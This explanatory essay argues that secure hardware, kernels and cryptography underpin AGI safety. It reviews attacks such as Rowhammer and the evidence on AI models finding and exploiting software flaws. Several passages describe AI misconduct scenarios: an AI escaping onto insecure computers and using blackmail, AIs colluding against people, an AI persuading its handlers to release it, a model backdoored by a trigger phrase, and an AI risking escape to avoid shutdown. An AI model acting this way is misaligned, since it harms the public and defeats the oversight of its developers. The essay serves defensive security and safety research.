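# Secure computing as a foundation for AGI safety and for defence against AI-enabled cyber attacks

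## What is secure computing infrastructure?

Secure computing infrastructure is the hardware, firmware, operating systems and cryptography that keep enforcing their rules under attack. Nearly every computer enforces rules. For example, a bank's website should show customers only their own balances, and a game on a phone should not be able to read the owner's messages. Such rules mostly hold against honest users and ordinary accidents. Enforcing them against a skilled attacker is much harder, and widely used systems regularly fail to do it.

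Power grids, banks and hospitals run on computers, and attackers can now use AI to look for ways to break into them. AI systems also run on computers, so any limit that a developer places on an AI is only as secure as the machine that enforces it. In 2017 Christine Peterson, Mark S. Miller and Allison Duettmann argued that both problems call for hardware and software that can withstand attack. They were also concerned about AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Judging their claim requires knowing something about how the parts of a computer depend on one another.

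### From the chip to the operator

A computer is a stack of layers, and each layer works only if the ones beneath it do. The bottom layer consists of chips. The processor carries out instructions, and memory chips hold programs and data as bits, each stored as a tiny electric charge. Every higher layer depends on those bits changing only when a legitimate program changes them.

An attack called Rowhammer breaks that assumption. By rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of memory cells, a program can drain charge from the neighbouring row until a bit there flips, even though the program has no permission to write to it. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in April 2026 two research teams independently used this attack on Nvidia graphics cards, the kind of processor that runs most AI models. Without exploiting any software bug, the teams corrupted the tables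 that record which memory a program on the card may use, which let them read and write the whole machine's main memory. One demonstration ended with a command window that had unlimited rights.

The next layer is firmware, the small programs stored in the machine itself that start the hardware and load the operating system. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) describes a phone with a flaw in its touchscreen driver, the program that operates the screen. An attacker could use the driver's access to an internal connection to overwrite the firmware, because the phone did not require firmware to be signed. The next time the phone started, the attacker's code would run before the operating system, and even a good operating system cannot defend itself against the code that loads it.

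The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, devices and the separation between programs. Processors have a kernel mode, with access to everything, and a user mode, in which a program can use hardware only as the kernel permits (Heiser, 2020, *The seL4 Microkernel*). An attacker who gets code running in kernel mode can therefore read or change any program on the machine. Rented servers often also have a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the kernel that divides one physical machine into separate virtual machines, each with its own kernel. An attacker who controls the hypervisor ordinarily controls all the virtual machines running on it.

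Applications such as browsers and text editors run in user mode, but that alone doesn't restrict them to the files they need. *Security Principles*, a chapter of the University of California, Berkeley's CS 161 computer security textbook, gives the example of an editor opened to change one file. On Unix and Windows, the editor receives all the rights of the user's account, including the right to delete every other file in it. Phones restrict apps more, since each app normally has no access to other apps' data.

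Cryptographic keys are secret numbers that programs use to encrypt data or to prove an identity. Their secrecy depends on the security of the lower layers, even when the cipher is mathematically sound. A key has to be in memory while the machine uses it, and an attacker who controls the kernel can usually read it there.

Human operators are at the top, and their mistakes affect the levels below. An administrator who gives a password to a persuasive caller gives away control of the machine, even if every chip and program in it works as designed. People also work around security measures that get in their way. CS 161 suggests that most users who are asked to restart for a security update click "remind me later". Designers can allow for such behaviour. For example, the US National Security Agency put the secret keys for its encryption machines in a token shaped like a door key, which an 18-year-old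 soldier with little training knows how to turn.

### The basic vocabulary

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) divide information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. Someone who copies a company's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, breaks confidentiality even though the original still works. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy information. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) broke integrity by flipping a single bit in a graphics card's memory, which cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. Availability means timely and reliable access to information. Several British hospitals lost it in May 2017, when they shut down their networks to contain the WannaCry malware and had to close emergency departments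 because X-ray images no longer reached the doctors.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system break its own security rules, and an exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of it. CS 161 illustrates both with a cash machine that checks the balance, then records the new balance, then pays out. A thief with $100 in the account starts withdrawing $100 and pauses the machine just after it checks the balance. The thief then withdraws $100 at a second machine, lets the first continue, and leaves with $200. The vulnerability is the gap between checking the balance and updating it, and the exploit is the thief's method of using a second machine during that gap.

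A threat model states which attackers, with which abilities and access, a defence should stop. Makers of safes state this plainly. In CS 161's examples, a safe for about $3,000 resists common tools for 15 minutes, while one for $50,000 or more resists an hour's work with tools, a cutting torch and a small amount of explosive. Software rarely comes with such a rating. Its attackers also have an advantage over safe-breakers, because they often lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. CS 161 advises designers to assume that an attacker whose method works once in a million times will try a million times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

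The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, defines the term as the protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. That wording can mislead, because the base also includes components that protect nothing. For example, a sound-card driver belongs to the base if it runs in kernel mode, where a flaw in it can defeat all the protection mechanisms. "Trusted" here means that security depends on the component, whether or not it deserves the trust.

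CS 161 uses the example of a server where only authorised users may log in through SSH, a standard program for remote login. The trusted computing base includes the SSH service, which checks users' identities; the operating system, which could alter the service's memory; and the processor, which executes both. A web browser on the same server should be outside the base if the kernel isolates it from the SSH service.

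A side channel is an unintended leak of information through timing, power use or another physical effect. Suppose a program compares a typed password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker with a precise clock can find the letters one at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this reduces the search from about 209 billion combinations to at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses.

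### Why size matters

In a conventional kernel such as Linux, the file system, network code and device drivers all run in kernel mode. A microkernel runs only a minimum of code in that mode, mainly to separate programs and pass messages between them. The other services run as ordinary programs in user mode. According to Heiser's introduction, Linux has around 20 million lines of code, while a well-designed microkernel has around 10 thousand.

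The table shows how this affects the expected number of flaws. The flaw rate and the share of exploitable flaws are invented for illustration.

| | Conventional kernel | Microkernel |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code in kernel mode | 20,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected flaws, at an invented 2 per 1,000 lines | 40,000 | 20 |
| Expected exploitable flaws, at an invented 1 in 100 | 400 | 0.2 |

If flaws occur independently, the chance that the microkernel has no exploitable flaw is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. For the conventional kernel, the same formula gives e^(−400), which is effectively zero. A team of specialists could also realistically check 10 thousand lines thoroughly.

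Published estimates of real flaw rates are close to the invented one. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses 1 to 3 flaws per thousand lines of code, and CS 161 gives 1 to 5. Biggs and colleagues assume an optimistic 0.5 and still estimate about 13,000 flaws in Linux, which had 26 million lines by their count.

The comparison somewhat overstates the microkernel's advantage, because a computer still needs a file system and drivers, and moving them to user mode does not make them less buggy. It does mean that a flaw in the sound driver no longer endangers the SSH service. A small kernel is not automatically secure either, and Heiser notes critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems with microkernels. Microkernels also add delay, since a request to the file system has to pass through the kernel to reach another program and again on the way back. Early microkernels were slow enough to give the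 idea a bad reputation, but Biggs and colleagues report that the round trip takes a fraction of a microsecond in later designs.

### Removing flaws, containing them, repairing the damage

Engineers can make a system more secure by removing flaws, by limiting how much of the system a flaw can affect, or by detecting attacks and repairing the damage. They can remove flaws through testing, code review and programming languages that rule out common mistakes. A more demanding method is formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that the system meets a written specification.

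Isolation and least authority limit the damage a flaw can do. Isolation prevents a program from reading, changing or contacting anything it has not been given access to, and least authority means giving each program only the access its task needs. For example, a Linux driver for wireless accessories contained a subtraction that could produce a negative number, which would make the next step copy a huge amount of data from the network into memory. Because the driver runs in kernel mode in Linux, an attacker could use a malicious data packet to crash the machine and perhaps take it over. Biggs and colleagues point out that on a microkernel, the same faulty driver could do little more than communicate with the Wi-Fi service and the programs that use the accessory.

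Their study tried to measure how much such containment would achieve. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical in the public register as of late 2017 and assessed what each would do in a hypothetical system that provided the functions of Linux on top of a microkernel. Of the 112 they could classify, the new structure alone would make 33 harmless to a security-critical application, and a proof of the kernel's correctness would eliminate another 12. With 19 others, an attacker could only shut down a particular service, and with 43 the attacker could still read or alter some data but not take over the whole machine. The remaining 5, including the touchscreen flaw, would still be critical.

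96% of the vulnerabilities would lose their critical rating, mostly because of containment; proof accounts for about a tenth. The figure is probably a best case. Nobody had built the system, and the researchers assumed a flawless application that places little trust in the services around it. They also graded the vulnerabilities themselves, and one of the researchers is a leading developer of seL4. Even if the true figure is much lower, it is hard to dispute that such a system would make critical vulnerabilities less severe.

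When prevention fails, defenders rely on detection and repair. CS 161 explains that detection involves a tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms. If either of two detectors can trigger an alarm, fewer attacks are missed but there are more false alarms. Requiring both to react has the opposite effect. Repair means fixing the vulnerability and restoring the system from backups that the attacker could not tamper with. This works tolerably well for integrity and availability, but does much less for confidentiality, because restoring a backup does not retrieve stolen copies of the data.

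### Secure against whom?

CS 161 states that no system is completely secure against all attacks. A claim of security is incomplete unless it specifies the property, the attacker and the assumptions, and "unhackable" specifies none of them. Heiser writes that even for a kernel proved correct, "all bets are off" if the hardware is faulty or if someone can make it misbehave, as Rowhammer does. The seL4 proof also does not rule out timing leaks, because its formal model of the processor omits timing. Such a proof is still very useful, since an attacker then needs something other than a bug in the kernel's code.

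Threat models also go out of date, sometimes within a day. The first two graphics-card attacks of April 2026 work only when the IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device may access, is off, as it is by default. The next day, Schneier reports, researchers unveiled another attack that works with the unit on.

### What cryptography contributes

Cryptography lets one layer or machine check what it receives from another. A software publisher can use a private key to create a digital signature for a program file, which anyone with the matching public key can verify. Changing a single bit of the file makes the check fail, so an updater can reject a forged update even when it comes from the right web address. Start-up checks use the same method. A chip that holds the maker's public key verifies the firmware before running it, and the firmware then verifies the kernel. Some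 chips can also sign a record of what they started, so that someone elsewhere can check it (attestation). For remote access, SSH uses keys to verify the identities of the server and the user, and encrypts the traffic so that nobody along the route can read it or alter it unnoticed.

Older versions of the text editor Notepad++ did too little to verify the updates they downloaded, and attackers exploited this weakness. State-sponsored attackers broke into the company that hosted the editor's website and redirected some users to servers with altered installers, according to WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State Sponsored* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* reports that the developer has since changed the updater to check both a certificate and a signature.

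A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key approved the file. Publishers routinely sign programs that contain undiscovered vulnerabilities, and a thief who obtains the key can sign anything. CS 161 therefore advises designers to assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except its keys, and to make the keys easy to replace.

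## Why would the safety of AGI depend on it?

The argument that AGI safety depends on computer security comes from a paper with a wider subject. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), also discussed molecular manufacturing and the ownership of outer space, and they offered options for debate rather than a finished strategy. Miller works on secure programming languages, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in the answer. The argument itself fills a single paragraph and has four premises:

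1. Knowledge of how to build AGI will spread quickly. Even if the first AGI stays in a perfect cage, other people will build their own and release them.
2. AGIs will often be able to find vulnerabilities in the systems they encounter and invent ways to attack them.
3. Only enforcement by other systems, which hold interactions to agreed rules, will limit an AGI at large in the world.
4. Such enforcement is only as reliable as the computers it runs on.

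Peterson and colleagues also give a shorter argument for their conclusion that a world safe against AGI would already have to be safe against cyber attack. Hacking is one of the things an AGI could do, so a world that could withstand everything an AGI might do could also withstand hacking.

That is close to true by definition only if "safe against AGI" means able to withstand a hostile one. People could also be safe because every powerful AI happened to be friendly, or because nobody built one. In the paper's abstract, the three claim only that trustworthy security is a prerequisite for the particular safety measures they propose. A reader who rejects those measures can accept that claim and still doubt the paragraph's broader one.

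### How well do the premises hold?

Events since 2017 give some support to the idea that dangerous abilities spread. In 2026 Anthropic declined to release its model Mythos to the public, citing its skill at hacking. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, and that OpenAI's models and open-source ones are also getting very good at hacking. Hacking is only one skill, though, and repeating a result is easier than getting it first. Training a leading model also takes more computing power than most organisations can buy, so knowledge of how to build one could spread faster than the means to do it. But someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train it and pays only to run it. How fast AGI spreads therefore depends partly on how well its makers secure their computers.

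In 2017, Peterson and colleagues predicted that AI attack software would discover unknown vulnerabilities while in contact with its target, and that it would probably arrive before AGI. They were right. *Why was cybersecurity automated before AI R&D* quotes Anthropic's assessment that Claude Mythos Preview "can surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, although the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

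An attacker's skill at finding flaws helps only if there are flaws to find. Peterson and colleagues stress that if a system is formally secure, its security is "independent of the intelligence of the attacker". Suppose a proof shows that no input can make a program write outside its own memory. A superintelligence looking for such an input will fail, just as a teenager would, because none exists. But a cleverer attacker is still more likely to discover an attack like Rowhammer, which violates the proof's assumptions.

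The claim that only enforcement would limit an AGI at large is the part of the argument most open to attack. "Enforcement" can be stretched to include courts and armies, but an AGI's own goals might also restrain it, if its makers had chosen them well.

The least controversial premise is that enforcement depends on its platform, since whoever controls a machine's kernel can change the rules that machine enforces. A guard who can cut the power by hand is a partial exception, but the guard usually relies on a screen to know whether there is a reason to.

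### One AI with the right goal, or many that check each other?

The main rival approach focuses on the AI's goals. Peterson and colleagues associate it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their account, Bostrom is mainly concerned about a hard takeoff, in which one AGI suddenly gets ahead of everything else, takes control of the world and pursues whatever goal it has. He would then consider it the most important precaution, apart from setting up the initial conditions correctly, to give that AGI a goal that serves human interests. Yudkowsky likewise regards the central task as building superintelligences that want good outcomes, which researchers call alignment.

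If someone built a dominant AGI with the right goal, it could protect people from every later AGI and repair the world's software, so secure computers might no longer be needed. On this view, effort spent on securing operating systems would be better spent on alignment.

Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a hard takeoff is more likely and more dangerous than a gradual one, but they doubt the remedy of giving the AGI the right goal. Its designers would have to know what people want, or ought to want. In Bostrom's example of what can go wrong, an AGI with the peaceful goal of making paperclips turns most of the solar system, including people, into paperclips. Yudkowsky has proposed aiming at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He has also suggested a less ambitious AGI that only carries out tasks, but calls even that "insanely difficult". Philosophers have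 disagreed for thousands of years about what people want or ought to want, and AGI may arrive before they settle the question.

Another objection to a single ruling AI is political. Peterson and colleagues describe it as a benevolent dictator at best. They argue that political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and began asking whether there had to be a single ruler.

They would prefer many AIs with different owners and aims, none strong enough to dominate. Their model is civilisation, which they regard as an existing superintelligence because it can solve far more problems than any individual, though it has no overall goal. People mostly deal with one another when both sides expect to benefit, and laws and institutions have gradually made it harder to gain by force. Their example of deliberately designing such a system is the US constitution. Its framers set institutions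 against one another mainly to prevent tyranny, and accepted that this would make government slower and less efficient.

Such a system needs secure computers because a deal is voluntary only if each side can refuse it. For example, a company can't refuse to pay an AI that has taken over the company's bank account.

The three also argue that if designers can control the first AGI well enough to choose its goal, they must also be able to stop it from seizing power, and could distribute the technology widely instead. This seems hasty, because controlling their own AGI wouldn't let them control a rival's. And if nobody can set an AI's goals reliably, distributing the technology produces many AIs with the wrong goals instead of one.

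Those AIs might also cooperate against people instead of checking each other. This possibility came up in a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over the world. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* describes the view of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that a takeover through biotechnology, hacking and persuasion is "far from a slam dunk" because people would have defensive technology. The post replies that in this scenario AIs would produce the defences, and the best AIs would all belong to one coalition, which could fail to deliver any defence that stood in its way. Any scheme in which AIs check other AIs has the same problem, especially if a few companies train them all by similar methods. Defences that people can verify without trusting their maker, such as software with a machine-checkable proof, would reduce the problem but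 not remove it.

But the alignment-first position also has a gap, because an aligned AI does what its owner wants, and some owners want to rob banks or shut down a neighbouring country's power grid. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that in a world with many powerful AIs, humanity could face an existential threat even after researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment, since nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. Alignment makes secure computing unnecessary only if the aligned AGI comes first and becomes dominant, and until then its developers have to keep other people away from it.

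### Four routes to harm

In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, made the case from the developer's side. They are concerned with the years before AGIs are at large, when a few organisations have models that others badly want, and they do not assume that this period will end soon. They argue that insecure computers could lead to catastrophe if someone steals a model, tampers with it or uses it to attack society, or if the model escapes.

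Ladish and Heim worry most about theft. They think states are likely to target AGI developers for military advantage, for economic gain, or because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that AGI is strategically decisive. An AI project is also hard to defend. The paper on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some need for access to the models. Any of those laptops might run a malicious browser extension, and the cloud servers they connect to run millions of lines of other people's code.

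Past thefts required widely varying levels of skill. The NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, for which governments paid millions of dollars, could take full control of an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. In 2020, by contrast, a group that probably consisted of teenagers manipulated a few Twitter employees to get their login details, then hijacked the accounts of prominent people such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

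The theft of an AGI would be worse than the theft of most secrets because it would discourage caution. Suppose a developer finds signs of dangerous behaviour in a new model and pauses for six months to correct it. A thief who has already copied the weights has no reason to pause. If developers expect such thefts, they also have less reason to pause, since they would lose their lead. Ladish and Heim argue that better security would ease this competitive pressure and make it harder for incautious groups to get AGI.

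Tampering can undo alignment work without anybody noticing, so even a developer who had solved alignment completely could release an unsafe model. An intruder who can alter training data might teach a model to behave normally until it encounters a certain phrase. Switching off a safety filter or changing the instructions the model receives may be simpler. *Existential cybersecurity risks and AI* (2023) lists, as one possible failure, a model hacked to make it break through the network security of a military database. It describes insiders as the most capable of causing such failures, but outside hackers, including those who work for states, as the more frequent threat.

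A model may also act outside the environment its developers allow. *Uphold Voluntarism*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), quotes a scenario by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an AI gains access to the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers. It takes over millions more machines, steals money from their owners' bank accounts, and uses blackmail, propaganda or payment to get people to work for it. The chapter points out that human criminals can already do all of these things. An AI could therefore begin without superhuman intelligence if it could escape its developers' environment and find enough poorly defended computers.

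Competent security could stop such an AI if it tried early, while it was roughly as capable as people or less so. Some people expect a misaligned AI to wait until it is sure to win, in which case ordinary defences would face their first test against an overwhelming opponent. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons to doubt this. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, and it might also overestimate its chances. Competent security takes more than a standard precaution. Ladish and Heim say that a developer who worries about a code-writing model and then relies on a Docker container, a common way of packaging software separately from the rest of a machine, has not thought like an attacker.

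Even an AI that obeys its user could be used to attack society. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of capable AI hackers would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Peterson and colleagues call the US electricity grid the most urgent case. They cite an estimate by the insurance market Lloyd's that a cyber attack on the grid could cause up to $1 trillion in damage, and say that repairs would take months and perhaps years. *Uphold Voluntarism* explains why such an attack has not yet happened on a large scale. Malicious software can be used on one more victim at almost no extra cost, but a coordinated attack on many different systems requires many different vulnerabilities. Until recently, skilled people had to find these one at a time, but AI removes much of that bottleneck.

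Of these dangers, escape depends most on the model's own goals, so better alignment would directly reduce it. A well-aligned model might also refuse to help attackers, at least while its safeguards are in place. But thieves can retrain a stolen model to remove those safeguards, and attackers who tamper with a model are attacking its alignment.

### Power without hacking

An AGI may be able to escape a secure computer without hacking it. Peterson and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2003 warning that a superintelligence on an isolated, secure computer with only a text interface might persuade its handlers to release it. They can't rule this out, but they don't find such gullibility plausible, and they suggest experiments to measure it.

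The reply is weak because the Twitter employees gave in to people who were probably teenagers, and an AGI could make far more attempts, on far more people, while knowing far more about each of them. *Uphold Voluntarism* is more cautious, since it accepts that attackers can trick people into misusing their legitimate permissions even in a well-designed system.

A better answer is to limit what any one persuaded person can do. If releasing a model requires five people in different offices, the model has to persuade all five. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* treats people as a side channel, a way around a security protocol that engineers should plan for. It looks for safeguards based on limits that even a superintelligence can't overcome, such as the number of steps that some calculations require. But an AI that can easily exploit software has little need for persuasion.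 People who debate whether an AI could talk its way out are assuming that computers are secure enough to make persuasion easier than hacking.

Power gained lawfully is a harder problem, because an AI could earn money, buy companies, hire lobbyists and become indispensable without breaking any access rules. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* treats this gradual build-up separately from an attack on vulnerable infrastructure. Schneier expects AI to expose "a deluge of vulnerabilities" in other systems of rules as well, and tax law is an obvious candidate. Even a flawless computer will process a transaction that a loophole makes legal.

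Peterson and colleagues partly concede this. They argue that civilisation serves people's interests as long as people have skills or capital to offer in exchange, and that AGI would leave human skills with little or no economic value. They therefore propose "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. This proposal would be unnecessary if secure computers and voluntary trade were enough for people to do well.

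### What should an AI want?

Security also leaves open what an AI should want. Even if it perfectly blocks unauthorized access, it can't determine how an agent uses the access it has. Peterson and colleagues therefore treat security as one of six ways to align an agent's decisions with the wishes of a principal, the person or program that makes a request. The list comes from earlier work by Miller and Bill Tulloh, and applies to employees and software as well as to AIs. The examples in the table describe an imaginary company that lets an AI agent pay its bills.

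| Technique | Counterpart in software or economics | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent | Admission control | The company chooses a model with a good record |
| Inspect internals | Static analysis (examining a program without running it) | Engineers look for signs of deception inside the model |
| Allow actions | Least authority | The agent can pay only approved suppliers, and at most $5,000 a day |
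| Explain request | Abstraction design | The instructions define a valid bill and tell the agent to ask if in doubt |
| Reward cooperation | Incentives | Training rewards correct payments, whatever their number |
| Monitor effects | Reputation feedback | An accountant reviews payments and withdraws the agent after serious errors |

Computer security mostly belongs under "allow actions". In this example it limits the loss from a rogue agent to $5,000 a day, but the agent could still pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. Clear instructions and the accountant's review make that less likely, or at least less likely to continue. The three hope that techniques that can each be broken on their own will be much stronger in combination.

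They add that this approach doesn't depend on how intelligent the agent is. That is plausible for the payment limit, which the bank's computer applies in the same way to any agent, but much less plausible for inspection and monitoring. A more capable agent could be better at hiding its intentions from engineers and its errors from accountants, and safety would then depend more on the $5,000 limit.

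### Could the defences come too late?

Peterson and colleagues expect secure systems to be adopted slowly, because most of the world's software rests on older designs. If AGI arrives first, a requirement that nobody can meet in time is not much use. Partial progress may also achieve little against an attacker who can choose the target. If engineers secure nine machines on a hospital's network, the attacker may still get in through the tenth.

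There are two hopeful replies, and both rely on AI. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin argues that AI can search for flaws far more thoroughly than people could. If defenders found every vulnerability, attackers would have none left to use, and searching software before release would keep new ones from reaching users. Chauvin thinks it is reasonable to doubt that defenders will ever get that far, since each generation of models might keep finding more elaborate flaws than the last. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* addresses the worry about how AI developers will protect model weights around the arrival of AGI. By assumption, developers will have very capable AIs by then, and could use them for security in several ways besides repairing software.

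The second reply applies better to a rich laboratory with modern equipment than to a hospital with an old scanner that no longer gets updates. *Models finding software vulnerabilities is not the primary* also raises the possibility that AI will find hardware flaws that no firmware update can fix. Someone would then have to replace the devices, which takes much longer than distributing a patch, and defenders could lose any head start in the meantime. Defenders may well have the advantage in the end, but the transition could be dangerous for everybody who is slow to update.

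### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

A condition is necessary for a result if the result can't occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run but not sufficient, because the car also needs a working engine. Good tyres are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe arrival, but they make it more likely.

Nobody in this debate seriously claims that secure computing is sufficient for AGI safety. *Uphold Voluntarism* calls secure foundations "necessary, but ... far from sufficient", since an AGI could also do harm through persuasion or lawful power. It is also hard to argue that secure computing is strictly necessary. With luck, a laboratory with mediocre security might build an aligned AGI before anyone stole its work, and that AGI might deal with every later threat. Secure computing is necessary in a narrower sense, because people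 can't reliably withstand a hostile AGI if it can take over the computers they use. More generally, it makes a good outcome more likely, and the question is by how much.

Even imperfect security can gain time against human thieves or an AI at roughly human level. It could prevent the theft of an unfinished model while its developers correct it, or hold a prototype in its test environment until they notice that something is wrong. How much this helps depends on how the developers use the time. Sceptics argue that only near-perfect security would help, because an AGI could find very subtle bugs and would attack the weakest machine. That may be true of an AGI far more intelligent than people, but it is not true of these less capable attackers.

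Partial protection against every threat can reduce risk as much as complete protection against half the threats. Suppose, for illustration, that theft, tampering, escape and attacks on society each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, independently of the others. The overall risk is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Eliminating two of the four risks would lower it to 19%, while halving all four would lower it to about 18.5%.

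If there is also a 10% risk that an AGI gains control by persuasion or lawful means, the total risk rises to about 41%. Perfectly secure computers would lower the total to 10%, removing about three quarters of the risk. Only other measures could reduce the rest.

The assumption that the routes are independent is doubtful, and it could make the estimated risk too low or too high. Attackers who find two routes closed may put more effort into the others. If that raised the risk from each remaining route from 10% to 15%, closing two routes would leave a total risk of about 28% instead of 19%. The routes may also share a cause. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that one flaw in a widely used kernel opens all four routes, and otherwise all four stay closed. The total risk is then 10%. Closing two routes in software above the kernel would not reduce it, but repairing the kernel would eliminate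 it.

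## How capable are AI systems at breaking software and cryptography?

A flaw in a widely used kernel can open every route to harm at once, but someone must first find it and work out how to exploit it. In 2026, AI systems began finding large numbers of flaws and working out how to exploit them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The first detailed evidence came in April 2026 from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the model it had decided not to release to the public. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the model search real programs, including operating systems, browsers and video software, for zero-days, which are flaws that nobody has yet reported. They chose zero-days because a model that "finds" a published flaw may only be reproducing it from its training data.

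The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then produced either a bug report with a demonstration or a statement that it had found nothing. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each report was real and serious.

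Most of the reported flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Standard tools detect such an error when it occurs, which makes it easier to check whether a flaw the model reports is real. The results are weaker evidence about other kinds of flaw, such as a mistake in the rules for who may log in, which no tool flags automatically.

The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

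Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. The program divides each frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". If a frame has enough slices, a real one gets that number, and the program treats it as missing. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, and years of automated testing with millions of random files had missed the problem. The researchers doubted that anyone could turn the flaw into a working exploit.

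Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at building exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had tried several hundred times to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. In software that runs virtual machines, however, it found a flaw that let a guest machine write into the host's memory but could not build a working exploit.

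Outsiders could check little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and published digital fingerprints of the documents, to prove later that they had held them. They based their estimate of thousands of serious flaws partly on a review of 198 reports, in which hired experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in impressive results. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes the profession as divided, with Bruce Schneier calling the announcement a marketing stunt.

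### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The most careful attempt to settle the dispute is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics saw no difference between the two models because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

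The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in model use to search their software, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Aisle's results with smaller models also suggest this, although recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl, so few flaws may have been left to find.

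Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. A working exploit helps with false alarms because it proves that a flaw is real, so an expert doesn't need to check. The ability to write exploits also helps attackers, who can exploit a newly published flaw before most users have installed the fix.

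A real attack usually takes several steps across a network. The British government's AI Security Institute built simulated networks to test models on such attacks, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of the networks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed each time. These networks contained vulnerabilities by design, and Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users said that people still had to direct the models and check their results.

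### Nearly a thousand ways to take over Linux

Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025) is devoted to a single unknown flaw that OpenAI's o3 model found in the Linux kernel. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was counting such flaws in the hundreds. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes a run against the latest kernel with a then-unreleased model. The table gives the numbers at each stage, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) and Enter.co's *OpenAI*.

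| What the AI agents did | Result |
|---|---|
| Selected security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach | 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel |
| Searched it for flaws | 2,308 candidates within 12 hours |
| Tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced |
| Built exploits for the most promising | 1,169 that gave full control, and 291 that leaked information |
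| Grouped the full-control exploits by underlying flaw | 948 distinct flaws |

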